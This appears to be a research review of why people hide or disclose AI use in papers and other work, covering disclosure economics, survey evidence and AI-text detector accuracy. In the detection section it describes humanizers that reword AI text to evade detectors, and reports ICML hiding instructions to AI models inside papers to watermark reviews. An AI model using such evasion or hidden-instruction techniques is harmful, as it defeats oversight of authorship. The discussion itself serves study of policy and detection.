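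Mandatory disclosure always lowers creators' total profit. Human-made work earns the same under both policies, but AI-made work earns less under mandatory disclosure because its creator must either accept the label for certain or risk a penalty and a loss of trust on top of it. In the example above, with a detection rate of 0.6, the platform's revenue rises by about 5% and creators' total profit falls by about 11%. Viewers see less unlabelled AI content, but the average quality of what they see improves only if AI-made work is worse than human work.

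These results apply to a narrower question than most rule-makers face. Wu and colleagues choose the policy that maximizes platform profit, so viewers' interest in knowing how a piece was made counts only if it changes what they watch. A journal or a court may want to know who did the work regardless of its quality, and has no reason to drop its penalties just because AI has improved.

Wu and colleagues' treatment of false positives is a more serious weakness. The detector is equally accurate on work made with and without AI, so one with a detection rate of 0.6 also flags 40% of human-made pieces. They assume that an appeal clears all of these without any burden on their creators. If appeals took time or sometimes failed, the rule would also hurt creators who used no AI, making it less worthwhile to avoid AI.

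Viewers in the model are also very trusting. In the right-hand column of the table, 98% of creators hide AI use when there is no penalty, yet viewers still value every unlabelled piece as if they suspected nothing. Economists who study disclosure have long argued that a sensible audience would draw conclusions when a creator discloses nothing.

### Why silence should look bad

The unravelling argument predicts that nearly everyone discloses without any rule. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, trace it to work by Viscusi in 1978 and by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Suppose sellers' goods are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, each seller can prove the quality for free, and buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth.

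1. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect average quality and pay 50.
2. Sellers with goods above 50 can get more by proving it, so they do. Buyers now know that a silent seller's goods are below 50, and pay 25.
3. Sellers with goods above 25 then prove their quality as well, and the price of unproven goods falls to 12.5.
4. This continues until only the seller with the worst goods has no reason to speak.

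If people could prove how little AI they had used, those who had used none would do so. Light users would then prove that they were not heavy users, and readers would assume that anyone who stayed silent had used AI the most. Nobody would gain by hiding AI use, even without detectors or sanctions.

Unravelling can stop early if disclosure is costly, as Jovanovic showed in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983. If proving quality costs 10, sellers with goods worth less than 20 now stay silent, and buyers pay them 10, the average value of those goods. A seller whose goods are worth exactly 20 gets 10 with or without proof. If proof costs 30, the threshold rises to 60. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes Verrecchia's general result as being that a higher fixed cost of disclosure raises the threshold for disclosing. But Bertomeu and colleagues show that everyone may disclose despite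 a fixed cost if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because buyers then assume the worst about sellers who stay silent.

In Verrecchia's model, sellers pay the same disclosure cost whether their news is good or bad. The penalty for disclosing AI use is different because it is the audience's reaction to what it regards as bad news. The AI equivalent of Verrecchia's cost is the effort of proving that one used no AI, for example by keeping drafts and edit histories.

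A second obstacle, which Dye described in 1985, applies better to AI use. Some managers have no information to disclose and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. Similarly, an author who used no AI usually can't prove it, so an author who hides AI use looks the same.

Even perfectly logical readers can't treat silence as an admission in these conditions. If 40 of 100 authors used AI and none of them disclosed it, a reader should put the chance that any one of them used it at 40%. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, builds this inference into a model of economists deciding whether to disclose. For a paper with one author and no chance of detection, the author hides AI use when

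D(1 − g) > L

where g is the probability that readers assign to AI use in a paper that doesn't mention it. Silence no longer avoids the whole disclosure penalty, because readers already half suspect the author. If g is 40%, silence avoids 60% of the penalty. If g were 100%, as unravelling predicts, it would avoid none.

Fourie's full model also allows for coauthors. When a joint paper discloses AI use, readers can't tell which author used it, so each bears only part of the stigma. If authors didn't differ in how much they minded lying and stigma, papers that disclose AI use should have more authors than papers that don't. Among working papers issued since 2023, Fourie found that disclosing papers had only marginally more authors, and that economists were about as likely to disclose on their solo papers as on their joint ones.

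### What readers actually infer

In experiments, people are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling with a simple game in which a sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they weren't told, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who expected less scepticism withheld more.

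A buyer soon learns whether an unlabelled product was bad, but someone who reads a well-written email may never learn that a chatbot wrote it. Readers of AI-assisted work therefore get little feedback that would make them more suspicious.

Zhu and Molnar (2025) provide the best evidence on AI itself in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*. They asked 647 American adults to imagine that someone called Alex had emailed them. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback. ChatGPT had written all four. They then told each participant that Alex had written every word, that a chatbot had written everything, or that it could be either, or told them nothing about who wrote it. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. The next table shows the average ratings, in standardised units.

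| What participants learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote everything | −0.94 |

People who learned nothing about the email's origin judged Alex as favourably as those who knew that Alex had written it. In Fourie's terms, g was about zero, and saying nothing avoided the entire penalty. Even participants who had just read that a chatbot might have written the message reacted as if the chance were only 19%. We get that figure from where their average falls between the averages of the two groups who knew whether a chatbot had written it. The implied chance was lowest for the cover letter, at 14%.

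Zhu and Molnar call these impressions overly positive because 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. This criticism is too strong for the 19%. Someone who used AI on one or two of those days may have written most of their messages alone, and may have used AI only to edit the others. The zero is much harder to defend, because participants who thought about AI at all became more cautious.

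A second experiment, seven months later, had the same result. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that its 654 participants read messages such as an online dating profile or texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. According to Molnar's summary for The Conversation, frequent AI users penalized disclosed AI use slightly less than other people did, but were no more suspicious when nobody mentioned it. Molnar told Dolan that heavy users can come across as more articulate without harming their reputation "unless they admit that they used AI. And why would they?"

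The messages were imagined, no money or grades were at stake, and Alex had used AI for everything or nothing. Readers with more reason to be alert do suspect AI. Molnar says some university instructors now see AI in writing that may be entirely human, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines how readers voice the same suspicion in online reviews of books that carry no AI label. So g is probably well above zero at a conference or in a classroom.

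*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that when pictures have no labels, people tend to credit the ones they like to human artists, whoever or whatever made them. The study doesn't establish whether people like a picture because they think a person made it, or think a person made it because they like it. If the liking comes first, good AI work is fairly safe from suspicion when its maker doesn't disclose the AI use, and clumsy human work is more likely to be suspected.

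An explicit "no AI" statement gives readers something to doubt, unlike silence, though in the money-burning game such statements attracted only mild suspicion.

### Honest users bear the cost

People differ in how much they mind lying. When a disclosure rule relies on honesty, those who mind lying more disclose their AI use and are penalized for it, while those who mind it less use the same tools, hide that they did, and keep full credit.

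When honest authors disclose AI use, they also make readers less suspicious of authors who stay silent. Suppose again that 40 of 100 authors used AI, and that the 20 of them who most dislike lying now disclose it. Only 20 of the 80 silent authors used AI, so a logical reader would put the chance that a silent author used it at 25%, down from 40%. A silent AI user now avoids 75% of the penalty instead of 60%. This is the reverse of unravelling, in which each disclosure makes silence look worse. It happens because the people disclosing here are reporting what readers treat as bad news.

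Real readers seem to react to labels in a similar way. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that items without a warning gain credibility when others carry one, and that this effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims that appeared with human-made images. A rule that only some people follow can therefore increase the reward for ignoring it.

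Disclosure is also rare enough that authors who disclose look unusual. Fourie ran a detector of AI-like prose on recent economics working papers and found that only about one in eight of the papers it flagged disclosed any AI use. The detector can be wrong about individual papers, and light editing may not require disclosure, so this doesn't show that the rest were hiding something. But a reader who sees a disclosure may still assume that the author relied on AI more than most, even when others used it just as much without saying so.

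The papers that disclose AI use are not typical either. Fourie compared papers by the same economist and found that those with a disclosure named 0.55 more research assistants (papers without one averaged 0.83) and were about five pages longer. Of the disclosures detailed enough to classify, about four in five reported using AI for work such as coding or data analysis, not only writing. Authors may disclose more readily when AI did something substantial, or when they document everything carefully. Either way, conclusions drawn from disclosed cases may not apply to other AI-assisted research.

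### Which design choices change which terms

With detection and readers' suspicion both included, hiding AI use pays when

D > β(E + S) + L + (1 − β)gD

The last term is the share of the penalty that a person suffers from suspicion alone if nobody discovers their AI use. Each feature of a disclosure rule affects one or more of these terms.

| Design choice | Term it changes | Complication |
|---|---|---|
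| Hide AI-use statements from the people who score the work, or tell them not to mark it down | Lowers D | Reviewers lose information that may bear on reliability |
| Exempt minor uses such as grammar correction | Removes D for those uses | Authors must judge what counts as minor |
| Audit some work, or ask for process records | Raises β | Costs time and privacy, including for people who used no AI |
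| Publicise cases of concealment | Raises E | Does lasting harm if an accusation is wrong |
| Reject work or ban authors for false statements | Raises S | Has little effect when β is low |
| Ask everyone a direct question and require a signed answer | Probably raises L | Doesn't deter people who don't mind lying |
| Tell readers how common undisclosed AI use is | Raises g | Also increases suspicion of people who used no AI |
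| Give people a reliable way to prove that they used no AI | Raises g for those who stay silent | Needs evidence that is hard to fake |

Sanctions are the easiest of these to write into a rule, but they discourage hiding less when the detection rate is lower. If the detection rate is 0.1 and readers suspect nobody, lowering the disclosure penalty by $1 discourages hiding as much as raising the sanction by $10. Anyone a detector wrongly flagged would also face the larger sanction.

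## How often AI use is disclosed, and why it is withheld

Far more research papers show signs of AI help than disclose it. Some of the difference is due to concealment, but some arises because rules exempt light editing, authors don't know what to report, and estimates of AI use are rough.

### Signs of AI compared with statements about it

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025. Nearly all of these policies allowed authors to use AI but required them to disclose it. Only 27 journals banned AI use.

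He and Bu used a method that can estimate how much of the writing in a group of papers came from AI, but not how much in a single paper.

1. They took a group of abstracts, such as all those from one month, and counted how often each adjective appeared.
2. They treated the group as a mixture of human and AI text. If a fraction α is AI text, an adjective should appear at the rate (1 − α)H + αA, where H is its rate in human text and A is its rate in AI text.
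3. They chose the value of α that made the counts for all the adjectives together most likely.

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI-written ones. If 3% of this month's abstracts contain it, we would estimate from that word alone that α, the AI-written share, is 20%. The calculation doesn't show which abstracts are AI-written.

He and Bu found that the estimated share of AI text grew about equally fast in journals with and without a policy. AI use could keep growing even if every author followed a rule that allows AI and asks them to report it, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the policies failed, as the paper's title suggests. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to affect the papers.

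The disclosure count is a better test of compliance. Of 75,172 full texts published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI help with writing. The rate was rising and reached 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimate that in that quarter about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. They got this figure by dividing the estimated AI share, which must have been about 17%, by the disclosure rate, rather than by identifying and checking individual papers.

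A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), a report on the study, objected that the authors under suspicion may not have used AI at all. That is a good reason not to accuse any one author, but it doesn't explain the overall trend. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) tracked 31 words associated with language models in the abstracts of engineering articles. From March 2023 to the end of 2025, these words appeared 82% more often than their earlier trend predicted. Four equally formal words that are not on published lists of AI-associated words appeared 16% less often. If engineers had simply started writing more formally, both groups should have become more common.

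The figure of 40 to 1 is more doubtful because the disclosure rate depends heavily on which papers are in the sample. Cokyasar also searched 12,866 full texts, including subscription articles, and found that 3.7% of those from 2025 disclosed AI help with the text. The study by He and Bu relied on download links that lead mostly to open-access copies, so its sample probably included few papers from Elsevier, which asks for a separate AI declaration. With a disclosure rate of 3.7% and an AI share of 17%, the ratio would be about 5 to 1. This calculation combines figures from different fields and periods, but it shows how much the ratio could change.

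In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by measuring both rates in the same journal. They ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195 as containing more than 10% AI-generated text, and only six of those disclosed AI help with the writing. Some of the 195 were probably false positives, since the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles a month before generative AI became popular. Others appeared before August 2023, when the journal began requiring disclosure. But the detector flagged only six of the 15 articles that disclosed AI help, so it may have missed undisclosed use too.

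### Why the gap is not a count of broken rules

Authors who don't disclose AI use may not be breaking any rule. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) describes an exemption for copyediting as an emerging standard among publishers. Word frequencies can't distinguish a paper a model polished from one it wrote. An author who had a model smooth the English of a finished paper could therefore add to the estimated share of AI-assisted papers without being required to disclose anything.

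Gray estimates that more than 10% of papers published in 2024 show signs of AI, and found 1,551 disclosures among about 2.6 million articles in the Web of Science database. Even if nine in ten of the papers with signs of AI had only exempt editing, about 26,000 others would still have required disclosure, roughly 17 times as many as Gray found.

Gray's search probably missed many statements, though. If 1.1% of all papers disclosed AI use, as in Cokyasar's engineering sample for 2024, there would have been about 29,000 disclosures, more than the 26,000 papers with more substantial use. Some shortfall would remain, because most disclosures are about editing and so wouldn't come from those papers. A large amount of AI use is clearly undisclosed, but nobody can yet say how much of it breaks a rule.

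### Medical journals that ask every author

Two research letters in the medical journal JAMA measured how often authors disclosed AI use when they submitted manuscripts. MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals disclosed AI use. The rate rose from 1.7% in August 2023 to 6.0% in October 2025. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 5.7% among 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ journals in 2024. Both publishers require authors to answer a question about AI, so those who didn't disclose it can't simply have missed a line in the guidelines.

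AlFayyad and colleagues contrast their figure with earlier studies that put AI use at between 28% and 76%. This overstates the gap between use and disclosure, because the surveys mostly ask whether researchers use AI in general, and those who do may not have used it for a particular manuscript. For a closer comparison, Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to ten cancer research journals and found AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts from 2024. False positives can't account for much of that, since the detector flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. The journals are different, but the rate is four times what BMJ authors disclosed in the same year.

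Published medical papers have similarly low disclosure rates. Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026), in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, found disclosure statements in 51 of 2,046 research articles (2.5%), and a few of those said that no AI was used. *Lexical Diffusion* reports a rate of 4.4% for one ophthalmology journal between January 2024 and May 2026.

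### Computer science conferences

Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. Most were about editing. Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 researchers, who thought editing was among the tasks least in need of disclosure.

| Task done with AI | Need for disclosure (1 to 5) | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
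|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Just under 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Editing would dominate the statements even if every author were honest, because far more papers need editing than need synthetic data. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that authors are hiding the more important uses. Detecting concealment would require knowing how many authors used AI for each task, which can't be determined from the statements. The mismatch does mean that readers get a great deal of information they consider unimportant.

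### Why computer scientists disclose more

The disclosure rate at ICLR was more than ten times the highest rate at the JAMA Network journals. Computer scientists may use AI more than doctors do, but not by enough to explain that difference. In the estimates that Gray collected, up to 22% of computer science preprints showed signs of AI by September 2024, compared with at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts that year.

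Within a field, the wording and placement of the request affect how often authors disclose. In Cokyasar's engineering sample, 7.0% of Elsevier's articles from 2025 disclosed AI use, compared with 1.3% at all other publishers combined. Part of that gap may come from the search, which looked for set phrases and would have missed unusual wording. ICLR, which encouraged authors to add a separate section, also had a higher rate than EMNLP, which let them answer in a checklist. But Mohapatra and Pruthi counted all submissions at ICLR and only accepted papers at EMNLP, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

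However, being asked to disclose can't explain the gap between fields, because the medical publishers had a compulsory question about AI use and ICLR 2026 did not. Enforcement is also an unlikely explanation, since Mohapatra and Pruthi say the conferences did not strictly enforce their policies.

Norms are the most likely remaining cause. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite research in which people in quantitative and experimental fields were more open to using AI and to disclosing it. ICLR also makes submissions public, so authors can see that many of their colleagues disclose. Adding a standard statement then takes almost no effort. One such statement appeared in 95 submissions, and a detector classed it as AI-generated.

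Authors may disclose more serious uses of AI when the disclosure section is compulsory. In Leysen and colleagues' sample from ICLR 2027, which made the section compulsory, about 62% of statements described help with code or with the research itself. A year earlier, 16% had mentioned code. But AI could do much more research in 2026 than in 2025, so the rule change may not be the main reason for the difference.

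### Why authors stay silent

Researchers and publishers have suggested four main reasons for not disclosing AI use. Each predicts a different pattern.

| Reason | What should happen if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Fear of stigma | Authors report minor uses and leave out those that readers would mind most |
| Unclear thresholds | Disclosure becomes common once journals ask a plain question |
| The use seems trivial | Authors report major uses and leave out editing |
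| Nobody checks | Disclosure rises when authors expect an audit |

In an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 44% were concerned that disclosing AI use would harm how others saw their work (Heaton 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). *The Disclosure Tax*, a mathematics blog from Washington University in St. Louis, describes colleagues who use AI daily and recommend it but hesitate to mention it in a paper. They rarely say that their use isn't worth disclosing, and worry more about being judged for it. This is one mathematician's impression, but it fits the penalties found in experiments.

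The uses that authors disclose also suggest stigma. Gray cites a survey in which 28% of researchers had used AI for editing and 8% for generating drafts, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. In the small sample of published disclosures that Gray cites, about 80% reported proofreading or editing and 3.5% reported generating text, or about 23 to 1. The JAMA Network declarations fall in between, with language correction about 12 times as common as drafting. The survey asked whether researchers had ever used AI for these tasks, while the disclosures cover single papers, so the ratios needn't match exactly. But for honest disclosure to produce a difference this large, authors who draft with AI would have to do so much less often than authors who edit with it.

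Ans and colleagues found something similar in the wording of disclosure statements, which averaged 43 words. Authors typically named the tool and said in general terms that it had improved the text. Ans and colleagues call this "safe" disclosure.

Authors may also be removing signs of AI use from their text. Gray reports that the most widely publicised signs, such as the word "delve", became less common soon after studies identified them in spring 2024, while less publicised ones kept spreading. Gray suggests that authors were either hiding their AI use or had learned that these words were bad style. Gray leans towards concealment because so few papers disclose AI use, and an author who only wanted better prose would have no reason to omit the disclosure. But authors who used AI only to edit their text may have been exempt from disclosing it, which weakens this argument.

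Confusion about the rules is even more widespread than fear. In the Oxford survey, 74% of researchers were unclear about what they should disclose, and the publisher has since revised its guidelines. Only 36% kept records of their AI use, so many of the others would struggle to write an accurate statement months later. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* discusses a study that reported AI use in 90% of the orthopaedic papers it examined and disclosure in 1%, and argues that inconsistent rules and false positives probably explain part of that gap. Editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* were unsure whether authors knew what the journals required.

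The medical journals provide the best test of whether confusion is enough to explain why authors don't disclose AI use. According to Perlis and colleagues, the JAMA Network asks whether authors used AI to create or edit the manuscript, or to assist with either. An author who had a chatbot polish the text should have little doubt about the answer, yet the disclosure rate has stayed at 6% or below. *Author AI Disclosure*, a later reply to a reader from the researchers behind the JAMA Network count, still suggests that authors may differ over which uses they should disclose. Some surely do, but a question that mentions editing leaves much less room for disagreement than a vague policy does.

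Researchers can also withhold disclosure out of both confusion and fear. One researcher in the Oxford survey, unsure what to disclose, tried to "make sure my AI use is undetectable". Someone who was only confused would have asked the editor or disclosed too much. This researcher expected to be penalized for disclosing and used the unclear rule as a reason not to.

The idea that authors leave out trivial uses has mixed support. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who doesn't report AI help with a task he could have done himself. It adds that working out what to report, and where, can take hours. But statements in medicine and computer science are mostly about editing, which they wouldn't be if most authors left out small uses. Economists fit the idea better, since most of the disclosures that Fourie could classify went beyond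 help with writing. Perhaps authors mention only substantial help when they volunteer a statement, but also report editing when a form asks.

Authors have good reason to think that nobody checks whether they disclose AI use. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study, told MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported" and that journals "simply have to trust authors to be honest". So little besides a dislike of lying keeps authors honest, and many researchers seem not to feel that dislike strongly. Ans and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they would be willing to.

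Little direct evidence shows whether checks would change this. In late 2023, the cancer journals banned reviewers from using AI, and the number of reviews flagged by Evanko and Di Natale's detector fell from 46 to 34 before rising again. Reviewers may have taken the ban seriously until they noticed that nothing happened to those who ignored it, but with numbers this small, the pattern could also be chance. Reviewers facing a ban are also in a different position from authors facing a disclosure rule.

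The evidence counts most strongly against the idea that confusion about the rules, or the triviality of the AI use, fully explains why authors don't disclose it. It can't separate fear of stigma from the belief that nobody checks, because both would keep authors silent in the same cases, and an author needs both a reason to hide AI use and a fair chance of getting away with it. A journal could separate them, though none seems to have tried, by telling some randomly chosen authors that reviewers won't see their answers and telling others that editors will audit a sample.

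### Research students and employees

Junior researchers disclose their AI use less often than senior researchers do. In a 2025 Springer Nature survey that Gray cites, researchers said about half of their AI use went undisclosed, rising to more than three-quarters among doctoral students and other early-career researchers. They may fear the penalty more because they have less past work to show what they can do without AI. They may also know less about the rules, and the survey doesn't show how much each reason matters.

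Employees often have no formal rule on disclosure, so their choice depends more on whom they would be telling. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026, *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*) asked people about recent tasks they had done with AI and received 52 complete responses. Some worked for companies that encouraged AI use, and some would tell colleagues they had used AI but not clients. Several feared that a simple AI label would make others think they had done no work, and preferred to explain what the AI had done. Willingness to disclose had little to do with pride in the result. One person wrote, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma." Most respondents were heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own networks, so the answers illustrate motives but can't show how common they are.

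In a much larger survey, reported in The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*, 46% of 7,200 adults said they would hide AI use in their work, and 54% said that others should disclose it. Many people may hold others to a stricter standard than themselves, but these percentages don't prove it, because they would be the same if everyone who would hide AI use also thought that others needn't disclose it. The survey came from Use.AI, a company that offers access to AI tools, and it measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

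## Whether undisclosed AI use can be detected or ruled out

Software can only partly check authors' statements about their AI use. It now recognises most text that a model wrote, unless someone has disguised it. It reveals much less about AI help with ideas, analysis or code, and it cannot prove that an author used no AI.

### What a detector measures

A text detector estimates how closely the wording of a passage resembles AI writing. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. Both kinds usually give the passage a score and label it AI-written if the score passes a threshold.

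A detector's score depends only on the words. If a model plans an experiment, writes the code and analyses the data, and the author then describes it all unaided, the paper contains no AI prose to detect. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, using stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. The commercial detector Pangram correctly classed 96% of them as human prose, although the ideas came from AI.

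Desai and colleagues also asked language models who came up with the ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI ideas in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. Even the better result doesn't show that a model could tell who thought of a hypothesis in a research paper.

### Accuracy on human, AI and edited text

The best detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people, and the language model Gemini 4 Carbon, given a simple prompt, flagged one. Each caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI. One of the researchers behind this test works for Pangram, but Epoch AI, a research group, got similar results from the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%.

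Disguised and edited texts are harder to classify. Epoch AI showed models five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models polish peer reviews that people had written before ChatGPT. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite published abstracts or write new ones, then ran the results through a humanizer, software that rewords AI text to evade detectors. The next table shows the share of each kind of text that two detectors flagged as AI.

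| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text from a short prompt | 100% | 99% | Epoch AI |
| AI text imitating a scientist's style | 75% | 76% | Epoch AI |
| Human peer reviews polished by AI | 3% | 3% | Saha and colleagues |
| Human abstracts from 2013–15 rewritten by AI | 64% | 38% | Karr and colleagues |
| AI versions of abstracts from 2013–15, after a humanizer | 2% | 4% | Karr and colleagues |

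The two results for edited text differ partly because Saha and colleagues told the models to keep the content and structure, while Karr and colleagues asked for at least some rewriting. Saha and colleagues also counted only verdicts of "AI", not "Mixed". In both studies a model had changed the wording, so these flags are not false positives. But they can lead to a wrongful accusation if the rule permits polishing or exempts it from disclosure.

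Humanizers don't always work. When Saha and colleagues reworded AI-written reviews to evade detection, Pangram still classed 93% of them as "AI" or "Mixed", and GPTZero 87%. The detection rate therefore depends on the author's effort as well as the detector. It is close to 100% for pasted chatbot answers, but can be close to zero if the author picks the right humanizer. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of sanctions than deliberate evasion. That holds for the tools they tested, though they didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning.

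### Writers working in a second language

Early detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025) reports that seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays from an English test for non-native speakers as AI-generated. A limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable, and these detectors classified predictable writing as AI-generated.

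Some detectors are still unusable on non-native speakers' writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and the false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

The leading commercial detectors do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with at least five essays. Among people who applied before ChatGPT's release, GPTZero flagged at least one essay for 0.8% and Pangram for 0.3%. The paper found no evidence of a higher rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. The old bias is also not universal, since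 *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable than those by native speakers.

These results concern unaided writing. People writing in a second language have the most reason to ask a model to improve their prose, so they probably still face the highest risk of being flagged for permitted editing.

### Why the same flag can mean different things

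Even an accurate detector can produce many wrong flags if few authors hide their AI use. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions, and its detector catches 90% of those with undisclosed AI text and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | 30% contain undisclosed AI text | 2% contain undisclosed AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions with undisclosed AI text | 3,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 2,700 | 180 |
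| Wrong flags | 70 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 97% | 65% |

If the conference in the right-hand column rejected every flagged submission, it would reject 180 correctly and 98 wrongly. A false-positive rate of 0.01%, close to what Desai and colleagues found, would reduce the wrong flags to one. But if 4,000 of the 10,000 submissions had used AI only for permitted polishing, and the detector flagged 3% of those, as in Saha and colleagues' test, there would be another 120 wrong flags. Only 60% of all flags would then be correct.

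The rate for whole papers could be lower, because the reviews in that test were only about 350 words long and a paper gives a detector more text to analyze. But Saha and colleagues caution that an author's style might cause the same mistake in passage after passage. Ten flagged passages from one author are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence.

The Decoder describes a proposal for "policy caps", in which an organisation sets the highest false-positive rate it will accept and then adjusts the detector to meet it. A cap limits the share of innocent authors who get flagged, but the share of flags that are wrong still depends on how common undisclosed AI use is.

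Estimates for a whole field are safer because researchers can correct for known error rates. In the right-hand column, the detector flags 2.78% of submissions. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate and dividing by 89% (the 90% detection rate minus the false-positive rate) gives the true figure of 2%, even though a third of the flags are wrong. Assuming no false positives would give 3.1%.

Isley and colleagues' study provides a strong estimate of this kind. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, but in 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of them as mainly AI-written. False positives affecting under 1% of applicants can't explain a share that large.

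Differences between fields are harder to interpret. In Karr and colleagues' sample, Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. They suspect that writing style partly explains the gap, but Pangram flagged no original abstracts from 2013–15 in any of the four fields, so more AI use in theology seems the likelier explanation.

### Other kinds of evidence

A watermark can be stronger evidence than a detector's score, because a checker can calculate how likely the pattern is to arise by chance. Authors also don't have to do anything extra or share their drafts. But a watermark identifies only the system that produced the words. Rewording can remove it, so a text without one may still have been written with AI.

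According to Saha and colleagues, ICML watermarked AI-written reviews in 2026 by hiding instructions to AI models in the papers it sent to reviewers. A journal can't watermark its authors' submissions this way because it doesn't supply the files they give to a chatbot. Metadata is less useful for prose because copying a passage into a new file doesn't copy the old file's metadata.

Process records can show that a text developed over days, with false starts and corrections. That is good evidence that the author didn't paste it from a chatbot, although someone could gradually retype a model's answer, and the records may not show where the ideas came from. Karr and colleagues recommend considering drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation alongside any detector score, but they didn't test how reliable these are.

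People who used no AI bear much of the burden of keeping such records. *Dream machine* (2026) mentions reports of students recording hours of typing and 1,300 revisions to answer a false flag for AI use. Anyone who writes on paper or deletes old drafts has little evidence to offer, while those with full records may have to reveal abandoned arguments, private notes or confidential data. Chat logs are more useful for supporting a claim that a model only corrected the grammar, though an author can leave out a damaging conversation.

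A journal could also audit a random sample of papers, asking the authors for evidence and letting them reply before deciding. Random selection would keep editors from choosing papers on a hunch, and few authors would have to share their drafts. The journal would need staff to examine the evidence, and the selected authors would lose time even if they had done nothing wrong.

Auditing a small share of papers would deter little hidden AI use by itself. If a journal audits 2% of papers and finds 90% of the hidden AI use in them, it catches 1.8% of hidden use overall. For an author who doesn't mind lying and whose readers suspect nothing, the combined harm from exposure and sanctions would have to be about 56 times the disclosure penalty to make hiding AI use worse than disclosing it.

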